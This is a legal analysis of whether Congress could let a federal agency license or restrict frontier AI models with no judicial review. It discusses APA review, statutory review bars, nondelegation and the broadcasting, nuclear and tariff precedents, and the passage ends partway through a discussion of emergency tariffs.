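# Whether US agencies can be given unreviewable discretion to license or restrict frontier AI models

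## What it means for a licensing decision to be unreviewable

US companies often need a license from a federal agency. Under powers granted by Congress, the Federal Communications Commission licenses broadcasters, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of sensitive technology. A company that thinks a refusal was unlawful can ordinarily challenge it in federal court, a process called judicial review. For some decisions, though, Congress has barred judicial review, which makes the official's choice final or nearly so.

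In 2026, members of Congress proposed a similar permission for frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. No court has decided whether Congress could also make an agency's decisions about those models final. The closest guidance comes from statutes on other subjects.

A hypothetical statute prohibits anyone from releasing a frontier model without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary may refuse, suspend or withdraw a licence whenever she determines that the national interest requires it, but she may not control a developer's use of a model inside its own business. The statute bars courts from reviewing any determination made under it.

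A developer applies and receives a one-paragraph refusal, along with an order to stop using the model in its own offices. (It could as easily have received the licence and lost it a month after release, with customers already depending on the model.) It sues, with four complaints:

- The Secretary ignored test results that pointed to the model being safe.
- The model designs proteins and does nothing else, so it is not a general-purpose model and needed no licence.
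- The order about the developer's own offices breaks the statute's express prohibition.
- The Secretary acted to punish the developer for its chief executive's criticism of the President.

The "national interest" sentence raises the issue of discretion, or how loose an instruction Congress may give an official. The nondelegation doctrine limits this by barring Congress from handing its lawmaking power to someone else, and courts apply it by looking for an "intelligible principle" in the statute. The sentence about judicial review raises a separate issue, which is how far Congress may stop judges from checking whether the official kept within her limits. Congress can write detailed conditions and let no court enforce them, or write a vague standard and still allow judicial review. The two issues overlap when a standard is so loose that a judge has nothing to measure the decision against, which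 alone can end the case.

### The ordinary route to court

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how federal agencies act and lets people harmed by agency action sue. The law professor Laura Donohue (2026) explains in *The National Security Administrative State* that section 706 requires a court to set aside a decision if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or if it violates a constitutional right, exceeds the agency's statutory authority, skips a required procedure or lacks support in the factual record. She quotes a 1983 Supreme Court decision under which an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence.

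All four of the developer's complaints fit somewhere on that list. The judge would ask whether the Secretary looked at the evidence and gave reasons that fit it, not whether the model is safe. A developer that wins on this ground usually gets a new decision rather than a licence. Section 705 also lets a court postpone an agency's action while the case is pending. For a product that competitors may overtake within months, that order could matter more than the final judgment.

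A decision can be subject to the APA even if it concerns national security. Military and foreign affairs functions are exempt from the statute's rulemaking and hearing procedures, but Donohue finds hundreds of cases applying the APA to security matters, including asset freezes, tariffs and security clearances. The President has a broader exemption. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the APA does not cover his actions, so courts can review them for constitutionality but not for abuse of discretion. If Congress gave the licensing power to the President instead of the Secretary, much of ordinary review would disappear even if no clause prohibited it.

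### Two exceptions

Section 701(a), as it stands in the U.S. Code (2019), withdraws APA review "to the extent that" either "statutes preclude judicial review" (section 701(a)(1)) or the action "is committed to agency discretion by law" (section 701(a)(2)). A statutory clause that precludes review is a review bar. Because of the words "to the extent that", a court can lose the power to hear one claim in a lawsuit and keep it for another.

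The leading case on agency discretion is *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park, Inc. v. Volpe* (1971). The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a stretch of interstate highway through a public park in Memphis, although Congress had forbidden such spending where a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. The government argued that "prudent" let the Secretary weigh parkland against cost, safety and anything else he thought relevant. The Supreme Court rejected that reading. It held that the exception in section 701(a)(2) covers only the rare statute so broad that "there is no law to apply", and that the parkland statute was not one. The trial judge therefore had to decide whether the Secretary had stayed within his authority and whether he could reasonably have believed that no acceptable alternative existed. *Califano v. Sanders* (1977) corrected a side point, holding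 that federal courts get their jurisdiction over such suits from a different statute, but the narrow reading of the exception survives.

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the exception did apply. Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that a refusal to enforce is presumptively unreviewable. The Court reasoned that an agency has to choose where to spend its staff and money, and that it generally does not coerce anybody by doing nothing. Congress can overcome this presumption by writing guidelines for enforcement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion*, the general test is whether a court would have "no meaningful standard" for judging the agency's choice.

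Under *Chaney*, a developer that loses its licence for an AI model would have a stronger claim to judicial review than a citizens' group that wants the Secretary to suspend somebody else's model. The developer is the target of coercion, whereas the group would be asking a court to order enforcement, and the court would probably dismiss its suit without reaching the merits.

A vague standard such as "whenever the national interest requires it" is often not enough on its own to leave a court with no law to apply. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed the decision to add a citizenship question to the census, although the statute told the Secretary to take the census "in such form and content as he may determine", because other provisions of the same statute constrained him. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which concerned a CIA dismissal, the Court held that the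 statutory claim was unreviewable. A licensing statute with only a national-interest test would look more like the CIA statute, while one with listed criteria, reports and deadlines would look more like the census statute.

### How clear a review bar must be

Courts presume that Congress wants them to be able to review agency decisions. *Judicial Review of Agency Action*, from the sourcebook of ACUS, the federal body that advises on administrative procedure, treats section 701 as embodying that presumption. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court asked for "clear and convincing evidence" that Congress meant to bar judicial review. It softened that standard in *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), explaining that a judge may find the intent in a statute's overall scheme.

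Courts use the presumption mostly as a rule of interpretation. When a clause can reasonably be read two ways, they choose the reading that preserves review. The statute in *McNary v. Haitian Refugee Center* (1991), a typical case, barred review of "a determination respecting an application" for an amnesty programme. The Court read this to cover only rulings on individual applications, so farmworkers could still challenge the procedures that the government used for everyone.

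The newest ruling shows the limits of this method. Temporary Protected Status lets people from countries in crisis live and work in the United States. The statute requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult other agencies before ending a country's designation, and it allows "no judicial review of any determination" by the Secretary "with respect to" ending one. Syrians and Haitians sued, arguing among other things that she had not consulted properly. Lower courts let the claims proceed because they challenged her procedure rather than the decision itself.

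In June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in *Mullin v. Doe* (2026). Justice Alito wrote that "determination" can mean a decision or the process that leads to it, and that "with respect to" widens the clause further. On this reading, sending the State Department a terse email was itself a determination, so courts could not review whether the email amounted to consultation. He distinguished *McNary* because it concerned a narrower phrase. Justice Kagan, dissenting, would have kept review of the procedural steps and used the presumption to settle any doubt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mullin v. Doe* (2026).

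The plaintiffs had warned that a Secretary could now grant a 50-year designation despite the 18-month statutory cap, or end one by tossing a coin. The majority replied that Congress could stop such abuse itself, for instance through the annual budget. On that view, a legal limit can bind an official even if no court can enforce it.

Little in this part of the opinion depends on immigration. The majority relied on dictionaries, on the statute's other uses of the word, and on a general principle of administrative law that when a final action is unreviewable, so are the smaller decisions leading to it. On 13 July, less than three weeks after the ruling, government lawyers submitted it to the court hearing their dispute with the drugmaker AstraZeneca, in a *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026). If a review bar for AI models used the same words, it would very probably block a developer's ordinary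 statutory claims, including the complaint about ignored test results.

Congress must speak more clearly to bar judicial review of constitutional claims. Under *Webster*, "its intent to do so must be clear". In a passage that only three other Justices joined, Justice Alito saw no need to decide whether the immigration clause met that standard, because he thought the Haitians' claim of racial discrimination was likely to fail anyway. Justice Thomas, in an opinion that no other Justice joined, thought that the words "no judicial review" covered constitutional claims and that Congress could bar such claims from the lower federal courts.

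### A scale of review

These cases allow several degrees of review between an ordinary lawsuit and no lawsuit. The table places the developer's four complaints on a five-level scale, under the usual assumption that constitutional claims remain available unless Congress clearly bars them.

| Level of review | What a court will examine | Complaints that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Full APA review | Reasoning, evidence, procedure, statutory authority, constitutionality | All four |
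| Statutory limits only | Whether the decision falls within the power the statute gives, and constitutionality | Protein model, office order, retaliation |
| Ultra vires review | Whether the official plainly broke a specific statutory command, and constitutionality | Office order, retaliation |
| Constitutional claims only | Whether the decision violated the Constitution | Retaliation |
| None | Nothing | None |

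Congress sometimes specifies the level of judicial review in the statute. Its review clause for the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations, as Donohue points out, repeats most of section 706 and lets the court consider classified information. Evidently, courts can give security-sensitive decisions something close to full review.

Ultra vires review, from the Latin for "beyond the powers", is a challenge outside the APA and the hardest level to define. It dates to *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), in which the National Labor Relations Board had put professional and other employees into one bargaining unit without the vote the statute required. The Supreme Court allowed a suit even though the statute did not provide for one. The Court has read this exception very narrowly since. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) limited such claims to cases where an agency acts entirely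 beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition, and made them unavailable where Congress has foreclosed every other form of review. The developer's complaint about its own offices would satisfy the specific-prohibition requirement. A court might still find that Congress had foreclosed it, since *Mullin* applied the immigration bar to all non-constitutional claims. The government had conceded that courts could correct some of the plaintiffs' extreme examples, but the majority declined to say whether that was right. It is therefore unsettled whether wording like the immigration clause allows ultra vires review or only constitutional claims.

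A case can also fall to the bottom of the scale without any action by Congress if it raises a political question, an issue that courts decline to decide because the Constitution leaves it to Congress or the President. The test comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962), in which Tennessee voters challenged legislative districts that the state had not redrawn for sixty years. The Supreme Court let the case go forward and listed six signs of a political question. The two that matter most today, both of which Thomas quotes in *Mullin*, are that the Constitution's text commits the issue to another branch and that judges lack "discoverable and manageable standards" for resolving it. The other four concern policy choices unfit for judges, respect for the other branches, the need to stand by a decision already made, and the embarrassment of conflicting official positions.

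The Supreme Court also said in *Baker* that not every case touching foreign relations lies beyond the courts. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), a dispute over whether a passport could list Israel as the birthplace of a child born in Jerusalem, it treated reading a statute and testing its validity as ordinary judicial work. None of the developer's four complaints looks like a political question on this approach. A claim that the Secretary had misjudged a foreign government's intentions would be the most likely to count as one.

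### Who interprets the statute

Where courts do have the power to review an agency's decision, they no longer have to accept its reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, as they did for forty years under the *Chevron* doctrine. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that section 706 requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. If the Secretary argued that a protein-design system was a "general-purpose" model, a judge could consider her reasons and still disagree.

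Keane (2025), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine After Loper Bright*, explains that when Congress directs an agency to define a statutory term, courts must respect the delegation. If a statute required licences for models "as the Secretary may define them", judges could therefore decide only whether the definition stayed within the statute's outer limits. Keane proposes a stricter doctrine than the Supreme Court now applies, under which courts would not find such delegations in merely ambiguous wording and would strike down statutes that delegate too much. Donohue cautions that the immediate effect of *Loper Bright* on national security agencies "should not be overstated".

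*Loper Bright* matters only where courts can still review the decision, because its rule comes from section 706, which does not apply to the extent that review is barred. A Secretary protected by wording like that in *Mullin* could misread "general-purpose," and her mistake would stand unless it was a plain breach that a court agreed to hear.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal statute expressly creates a licence for frontier models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June on advanced AI security set up voluntary government access to new models and expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The accord that six technology chiefs signed with him in September is also voluntary, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their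 sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would require approval before release. A separate bill to let the Homeland Security Department order shutdowns was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Until one of these bills passes, a federal order that stops a model's release has to rest on a power that Congress created for another purpose, as did the June 2026 export order against models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

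## Broadcasting and nuclear licences: how loose a standard Congress may set

If Congress creates a licence for frontier models, the statute must include some standard for granting or refusing one, but the Constitution allows that standard to be very loose. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for giving away Congress's lawmaking power only twice, both times in 1935, and a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the most recent challenge, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax". Federal agencies have granted and refused broadcasting and reactor licences for decades under phrases as broad as "public interest" and "health and safety".

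### The two statutes that failed

Both 1935 decisions concerned the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, a New Deal law meant to revive business during the Depression. One section let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced or taken from storage beyond state quotas. President Roosevelt imposed the ban, and oil companies in Texas sued.

In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* the Court ruled for the companies by eight votes to one. The section covered a narrow subject and gave the President a simple choice between banning the shipments and leaving them alone. But it set no policy on the excess oil, specified no circumstances that called for a ban, and required no finding before he imposed one. The majority found no guidance in the general declaration of aims that opened the act, but Justice Cardozo, dissenting, thought those aims were guidance enough.

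*A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* followed four months later, and this time the Court was unanimous. Another section of the act let trade groups write "codes of fair competition" for their own industries. Once the President approved a code, breaking it was a crime. A jury had convicted the Schechter brothers, who ran a poultry slaughterhouse business in Brooklyn, of breaking the code for live poultry in New York.

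Here Congress had required the President to find that the trade group was representative, that the code would not promote monopoly, and that it would tend to further the act's aims. But those aims were so broad that almost any code would have furthered one of them, and the President's power reached every trade in the country.

The government compared the codes to the Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair methods of competition", which is also an imprecise phrase. The Court answered that Congress had required formal complaints, hearings, findings based on evidence, and judicial review to keep the Commission within the statute. The codes had no such safeguards. So by 1935 the availability of judicial review already counted in favour of a loosely worded statute.

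### Broadcast and reactor licences

The Communications Act of 1934 tells the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to grant a broadcasting licence if doing so serves the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". In 1941 the Commission said it would refuse licences to stations whose contracts tied them too closely to a national network, for instance by barring them from carrying another network's programmes. NBC and CBS sued. They argued that the Commission could regulate only technical matters such as interference, and that "public interest" would be too vague to be constitutional if it covered anything more.

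The Court upheld the rules by five votes to two in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). Justice Frankfurter wrote that the phrase drew its meaning from the rest of the act and from the nature of radio, where there were more applicants than frequencies. It was therefore not "a mere general reference to public welfare without any standard to guide determinations". Congress had told the Commission to make the best use of a scarce resource. The decision still stands, and the Court cited it with approval in 2025.

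Little of that reasoning about scarcity applies to AI. Licensing one frontier model does not use up the space for another, so "public interest" in an AI statute would need a different source of meaning. Another passage of Frankfurter's opinion applies more easily. He pointed out that Congress had not authorised the Commission to choose among applicants by their political, economic or social views, and said that the case would be wholly different if it had. A developer refused a licence because its chief executive criticised the President could rely on that passage.

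The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has wording closer to what a frontier statute might use. It bars licensing a reactor if, in the licensing commission's opinion, doing so would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), a Miami resident objected to two reactors planned at Turkey Point, Florida, arguing that the Commission had to consider the danger of an attack from Cuba. The Commission had adopted a rule that applicants need not design reactors to withstand an enemy attack, and the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld it. The court described the act as "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it left to the agency.

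*Siegel* was not a ruling on the nondelegation doctrine, though people cite it for the breadth of that power. Siegel argued that the Commission had done too little under the statute, not that Congress had let it do too much, which is what a nondelegation challenger would argue. The case is still instructive because the court, as in the broadcasting case, used the rest of the statute to narrow a broad phrase. It concluded that "common defense and security" was mainly about keeping nuclear materials and secrets out of the wrong hands.

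### The fee on the phone bill

Courts judge such phrases by a test from a 1928 tariff case, *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States*. Congress may leave decisions to an official if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for the official to follow. The Supreme Court gave the fullest recent account of the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided in June 2025. A statute must set a general policy for the agency to pursue and boundaries it may not cross, both clear enough for "the courts and the public" to tell whether the agency has obeyed. The wider the power, the more guidance Congress must give. An agency needs little guidance to define a country grain elevator, but much more to regulate the entire national economy.

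The dispute was about fees rather than licences. Since 1996 federal law has required telephone companies to pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter the FCC divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue to get a percentage, and each company pays that share of its own revenue. For the first quarter of 2022 the figure was 25.2%, so a company expecting $100 million in revenue would owe $25.2 million, which it could pass on to customers. Congress set no rate or cap and told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient".

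The non-profit Consumers' Research sued with a telephone company and several consumers, arguing that the payments were taxes and that Congress must set a numerical limit on any tax it lets an agency collect. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the scheme down on a slightly different theory. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Kagan wrote for Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh, Barrett and Jackson.

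Kagan answered the objection about the missing number by pointing out that a number may not limit anything. A statute that let the Commission collect up to $5 trillion would have a cap but no real limit. The word "sufficient", by contrast, sets both a floor and a ceiling, because the Commission may collect neither less nor more than the programmes need. She borrowed an example from the oral argument, in which a friend told to order sufficient food for five people has not followed instructions if 500 boxes of pizza arrive.

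A ceiling tied to the programme's cost would not restrain the Commission if it could define the programme however it liked. Kagan found limits on the programme in the statute's list of beneficiaries and in its criteria for the services they receive, which must be affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already used by a substantial majority of residential customers. She read these criteria as separate conditions, each of which a service has to meet.

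Two other provisions seemed to let the Commission escape the act's limits, and an AI statute would probably contain similar clauses. The act defines universal service as an "evolving level" of service that the Commission redefines as technology advances. Kagan accepted this because the services could change while the criteria stayed the same, and a law that promised every home a landline would have become obsolete long ago. The act also lets the Commission add principles of its own in the "public interest". She held that any addition must fit the rest of the statute, so it can only narrow the agency's discretion further. In a footnote, though, the majority declined to rule on two clauses about "advanced" and "additional" services because the challengers had not argued separately about them.

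Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, said he was applying the same test. He thought the guidance Congress must give depends on the kind of power it delegates, and that taxation is among the government's greatest powers. He could find no case in which the Court had let an agency impose a domestic tax unless Congress had set the rate. He accepted that a cap on the total amount raised might sometimes be enough, but this statute set neither a rate nor a cap.

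Gorsuch also thought the majority had rewritten the law to save it. The statute requires the Commission only to "consider" the criteria, and for decades the Commission had maintained that a service need not meet them all. On Gorsuch's reading, officials were weighing competing factors with no rule for how much each should count. He noted that the percentage had risen from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025, and that spending had almost doubled after inflation. The majority replied that 1998 was a start-up year and that, counted from 1999, the companies' payments had gone from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars. The majority's figures are the better evidence on whether the agency acted without restraint, but they are weaker evidence on Gorsuch's point, which was that the statute would not have stopped it from doing so.

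In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), four justices showed interest in a stricter nondelegation doctrine, but one of them, the Chief Justice, joined Kagan's opinion in 2025. Gorsuch left his own stricter proposal aside because the challengers had not asked for it, so his opinion shows what three justices demand under the existing test. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, predicts that lower courts will develop two ideas that all the main opinions stress, that guidance must be proportionate to the power granted and that judges should read a phrase in context.

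### Testing "consistent with public safety"

If the frontier statute dropped the national-interest wording and said that the Secretary shall grant a licence when release would be "consistent with public safety", the phrase would resemble some that courts have upheld, including a clean-air provision, upheld in 2001, that called for standards "requisite to protect the public health". Justice Kavanaugh's concurrence in the telephone case also cites a 1794 embargo law that depended on whether "the public safety" required action, although that law concerned foreign trade.

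The standard "consistent with public safety" may not set the ceiling that Kagan's test requires. It stops the Secretary from licensing a dangerous model, but it does not obviously stop her from refusing a safe one, because no model is free of all risk. The clean-air provision did better because the Court had read "requisite" to mean neither more nor less than necessary. An AI statute could get the same effect by letting the Secretary refuse a licence only when refusal is necessary to prevent a stated harm.

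Congress would also have to say which harms the licensing power is meant to prevent. "Public safety" could mean stopping a model from helping someone make a nerve agent, but it could also cover bad medical advice or the effects of layoffs. A list of harms would be enough, as the list of beneficiaries was for the telephone fund in *Consumers' Research*. The definition of a frontier model could change with the technology, provided that the statute said what the definition was meant to cover. If the statute also let the Secretary add "such other models as she considers appropriate", a developer might challenge that clause separately, and the footnote in *Consumers' Research* leaves room to do so.

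Even a standard of "public safety" alone would probably survive, because courts tend to interpret such a statute narrowly rather than strike it down. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), four justices read a workplace safety law to require a finding of significant risk before the government could tighten its limit on benzene, partly to avoid a nondelegation problem. A judge could similarly read a limit on the agency's power into "public safety".

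The dissenters would be harder to satisfy. A licence is not a tax, so the rule about rates would not apply unless the statute also funded the licensing office with an uncapped charge on developers. But Gorsuch, citing *Schechter*, wrote that Congress must give "far more detailed instructions" when an agency is to regulate an entire industry. A list of factors for the Secretary to balance would not be enough for him. He would be more likely to accept a statute in which Congress made the policy choice itself and left her to find the facts, for example by requiring her to refuse a licence to any model that fails a specified test.

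The table applies both approaches to four possible standards. The results are predictions, since no court has ruled on any such wording for AI.

| Standard in the statute | Majority's approach | Dissent's approach |
|---|---|---|
| The Secretary may refuse any licence as she sees fit | Fails | Fails |
| Release must be "consistent with public safety", with no further guidance | Probably passes, read narrowly | Probably fails |
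| The Secretary may refuse only where necessary to prevent listed harms | Passes | Uncertain |
| The Secretary must refuse a model that fails tests described in the statute | Passes | Probably passes |

The telephone case is also relevant to outside testers. A private company projects the fund's costs, and its projections take effect once the FCC approves them. The challengers argued that this gave government power to a private body. The majority disagreed because the company only advises and the Commission makes the final decision, even if it almost never changes the figures. By the same reasoning, the Secretary could rely on a private laboratory's evaluation of a model as long as she made the final decision. A statute that made the laboratory's evaluation binding would be more vulnerable to challenge.

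### What the licensing cases leave open

Applicants and other affected companies could challenge decisions under each of these licensing statutes. NBC and CBS sued over the network rules, and applicants refused a broadcasting licence could appeal under a separate provision. The D.C. Circuit heard Siegel's case, and the Atomic Energy Act still makes final licensing orders reviewable. Challenges to the telephone fee went directly to a court of appeals. These cases therefore leave open whether a loose standard would survive in a statute that also barred judicial review.

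There is a respectable argument that a loose standard would not survive if Congress also barred judicial review. Courts uphold loose statutes by reading them narrowly, but a narrow reading limits an agency only if someone can enforce it. When Kagan wrote that the FCC would violate the law by collecting far more than it needed, she meant a violation that a court could correct. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Court justified executive rulemaking partly on the ground that action beyond the statute's terms "is open to judicial review". If no court could review the Secretary's misreading of "public safety", she could choose how far to follow a narrow interpretation of it.

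The opposite argument is that the test requires only that the words be clear enough for a court to apply, whether or not Congress lets a court apply them. That better describes how judges have used the test, and the Court leaned the same way in *Touby v. United States* (1991), although there Congress had only postponed review. The licensing cases are not authority for either view.

A bar on judicial review would not necessarily prevent a developer from challenging the statute as an invalid delegation. That is a constitutional claim, and courts can hear such claims unless Congress has clearly barred them. A court is also unlikely to treat the challenge as a political question. According to *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* (2025), in the *Cato Supreme Court Review*, no current justice has endorsed the view that nondelegation claims are unfit for judges.

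### Who may challenge a nuclear licence

In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), decided nine days before the telephone case, the Supreme Court left judicial review formally available but closed to most of the people who want it.

American power plants keep most of their spent fuel on site because the permanent repository planned for Yucca Mountain in Nevada has stalled. In 2018 Interim Storage Partners applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to store spent fuel in Andrews County, in West Texas. A state agency commented that the site might become permanent by default. Fasken Land and Minerals, which grazes cattle and runs oil and gas wells in the region, warned of contamination and asked to intervene. The Commission refused because Fasken had not raised a genuine dispute on a material issue, as the Commission's rules require, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that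 decision. In September 2021 the Commission granted Interim Storage Partners a renewable 40-year licence.

Texas and Fasken then sued in the Fifth Circuit, making the new and more basic argument that federal law does not let the Commission license private storage away from a reactor at all. The court agreed and cancelled the licence. The Hobbs Act, the 1950 statute that governs these suits, allows only a "party aggrieved" to sue, but the court held that anyone may challenge an agency for acting beyond its legal authority (ultra vires). According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), this holding conflicted with the decisions of four other appeals courts, one of which had ruled on the same licensing proceeding.

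The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three without deciding whether the licence was lawful. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that "party" is narrower than "person" in the APA. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the only parties to a licensing case are the applicant and anyone the Commission or a court has admitted as an intervener. Submitting comments does not make someone a party, just as filing a friend-of-the-court brief does not make someone a party to a lawsuit. Texas had never asked to intervene. Fasken had asked and lost, and it could not reopen that question by suing over the licence itself.

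Kavanaugh then turned to ultra vires review. Courts had allowed such suits before the APA, when people harmed by an agency often had no statute to sue under, and he was wary of letting these suits become an easy way around the limits Congress now sets. He quoted a lower court, which had called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds. He rejected the claim in this case for two reasons.

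The majority's first reason was that Texas and Fasken had presented an ordinary disagreement about the Commission's authority as a claim under the exception. They argued that its general power to license nuclear materials did not extend to this kind of site, but they could not point to the specific prohibition that the exception requires. The second reason was that they had another route to court, since anyone who seeks to intervene can get judicial review of either the refusal or, once admitted, the final licence. The three dissenters did not adopt the Fifth Circuit's theory either. Justice Gorsuch argued that Fasken had qualified as an intervener and that a 1982 law allows storage only at reactor sites and federal facilities. The majority said that history and precedent gave the Commission's view "significant support", but did not decide whether that view was correct.

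According to a commentary in the George Washington Law Review, nothing in the ruling is specific to nuclear waste. The same words in an AI statute would probably work the same way. A developer that was refused a licence would always be a party and could always sue. A state government or rival firm that thought the Secretary had licensed a dangerous model could sue only if it had been admitted to the proceeding, under rules her own department wrote. The successful applicant would have no reason to challenge its licence, so an unlawful licence could stand because nobody entitled to sue wanted to.

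The developer's complaint that a protein-design system is not a "general-purpose" model is the kind of argument that Kavanaugh said litigants dress up as an ultra vires claim, and it would fail as one. An express prohibition supports the developer's complaint about its own offices, but Congress could bar even that claim by providing one limited appeal and expressly ruling out any other.

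## Tariffs and arms embargoes: delegation in foreign affairs

Congress may give the President looser instructions about foreign affairs than about most domestic matters, mainly because he already has some constitutional power in that field, as commander-in-chief and as the official who negotiates treaties. A vague statute can therefore add to his own power rather than give him power that belongs to Congress alone. Courts also accept that Congress cannot foresee events abroad. A government lawyer defending a loosely worded licence for frontier models would have good reason to call it a foreign-affairs measure, because people in other countries could use a model released in the United States.

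### A chemical duty and an arms embargo

The leading tariff case, J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States (1928), gives only limited support for unreviewable discretion. The Tariff Act of 1922 let the President raise or lower an import duty by up to half to equalise production costs in the United States and the main competing country. Congress had set the duty on barium dioxide, an industrial chemical, at four cents a pound, but President Coolidge raised it to six by proclamation. The company imported the chemical through New York and had to pay the higher rate.

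The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the higher duty in *J.W. Hampton* (1928), the source of the "intelligible principle" test. Chief Justice Taft accepted that the difference in costs might be hard to measure, but he thought the aim of the statute was "perfectly clear and perfectly intelligible". He reasoned that Congress could let a commission set rates for interstate commerce under a stated rule, and that customs duties were no different. He did not claim that tariffs deserved a laxer test than domestic matters.

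The argument for a laxer test comes from *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). In 1934, while Bolivia and Paraguay were at war over the Chaco region, Congress let the President ban arms sales to both sides if he found that a ban "may contribute to the reestablishment of peace between those countries". President Roosevelt imposed a ban, and a grand jury charged Curtiss-Wright with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The company replied that Congress had given away its lawmaking power, an argument that had succeeded twice in 1935.

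In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), Justice Sutherland, writing for seven of the eight justices who took part, assumed without deciding that the arms embargo delegation would have been invalid if it had concerned only internal affairs. He upheld it because the President represents the country abroad and often has information that Congress lacks. Sutherland also made much broader remarks about presidential power, which the Court declined to treat as binding in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015).

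The justices still disagree about how much *Curtiss-Wright* decided. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a case about emergency tariffs, Justice Thomas relied on it for a "fundamental" difference between foreign and domestic delegations. Justice Gorsuch pointed out how little Congress had delegated in *Curtiss-Wright*. The resolution covered one class of goods and two countries, and it required a finding about peace after consultation with other American governments. On Gorsuch's description, it might well have passed the ordinary nondelegation test.

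### A tourist bound for Cuba

*Zemel v. Rusk* (1965) limited this reasoning. Louis Zemel wanted to visit Cuba out of curiosity, but the State Department refused to validate his passport for the trip. The Passport Act of 1926 let the Secretary of State issue passports "under such rules as the President shall designate and prescribe" and set no standard for refusing one.

The Court upheld the refusal by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren wrote that Congress has to legislate more broadly in foreign affairs than at home, but that a connection with foreign relations does not let Congress give the executive a completely free choice. He drew a limit from the State Department's practice before 1926, which included restricting travel to particular areas, and read the act as approving only the kinds of restriction that Congress could have had in mind. Justice Black, dissenting, thought the act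 gave away lawmaking power without any guidance.

Warren's method would not save a similarly bare statute about AI. If Congress let the Secretary of Commerce license frontier models "under such rules as the President shall prescribe", a court would find no settled licensing practice from which to infer limits on that power, so the statute itself would have to state them.

### The major questions doctrine

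The nondelegation doctrine limits what Congress may delegate. Courts use the major questions doctrine to decide whether Congress has delegated a power, and they will not read vague statutory wording as granting one of vast economic and political significance.

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned the Environmental Protection Agency's authority to limit power-plant emissions according to the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had usually based its limits on ways to make individual plants run more cleanly. In 2015 it decided that the best system included shifting electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power across the grid. The Supreme Court accepted that "system" could literally cover such a plan but, by six votes to three, required "clear congressional authorization" for so large a power and found none. The agency had discovered the power in a little-used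 part of an old statute, and Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme.

Justice Barrett illustrates the major questions doctrine with a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. Few people would take that as permission for two days at an amusement park and a night in a hotel, even though the children would enjoy it. Barrett sees the doctrine as a way of reading words in context. Justice Gorsuch replies that the example works only because the babysitter is exercising someone else's authority. He treats the doctrine as a firm rule that protects Congress's power, and he would require more explicit wording than Barrett would.

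A new statute that expressly required a licence to release a frontier model should satisfy both of them on the licence requirement itself. The doctrine is a greater threat to an agency that claims the same power under an old law. It could still limit the Secretary under a new statute if she used licence conditions for something Congress had not mentioned, such as controlling developers' prices.

### The 2026 tariff ruling

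The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 applies when the President declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. He may then investigate, "regulate", compel, cancel or prohibit dealings, including "importation", in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He may also block these dealings while he investigates them.

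In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He imposed tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican imports and at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% for a time. Small businesses and twelve states sued, arguing that the power to "regulate" imports did not include the power to tax them.

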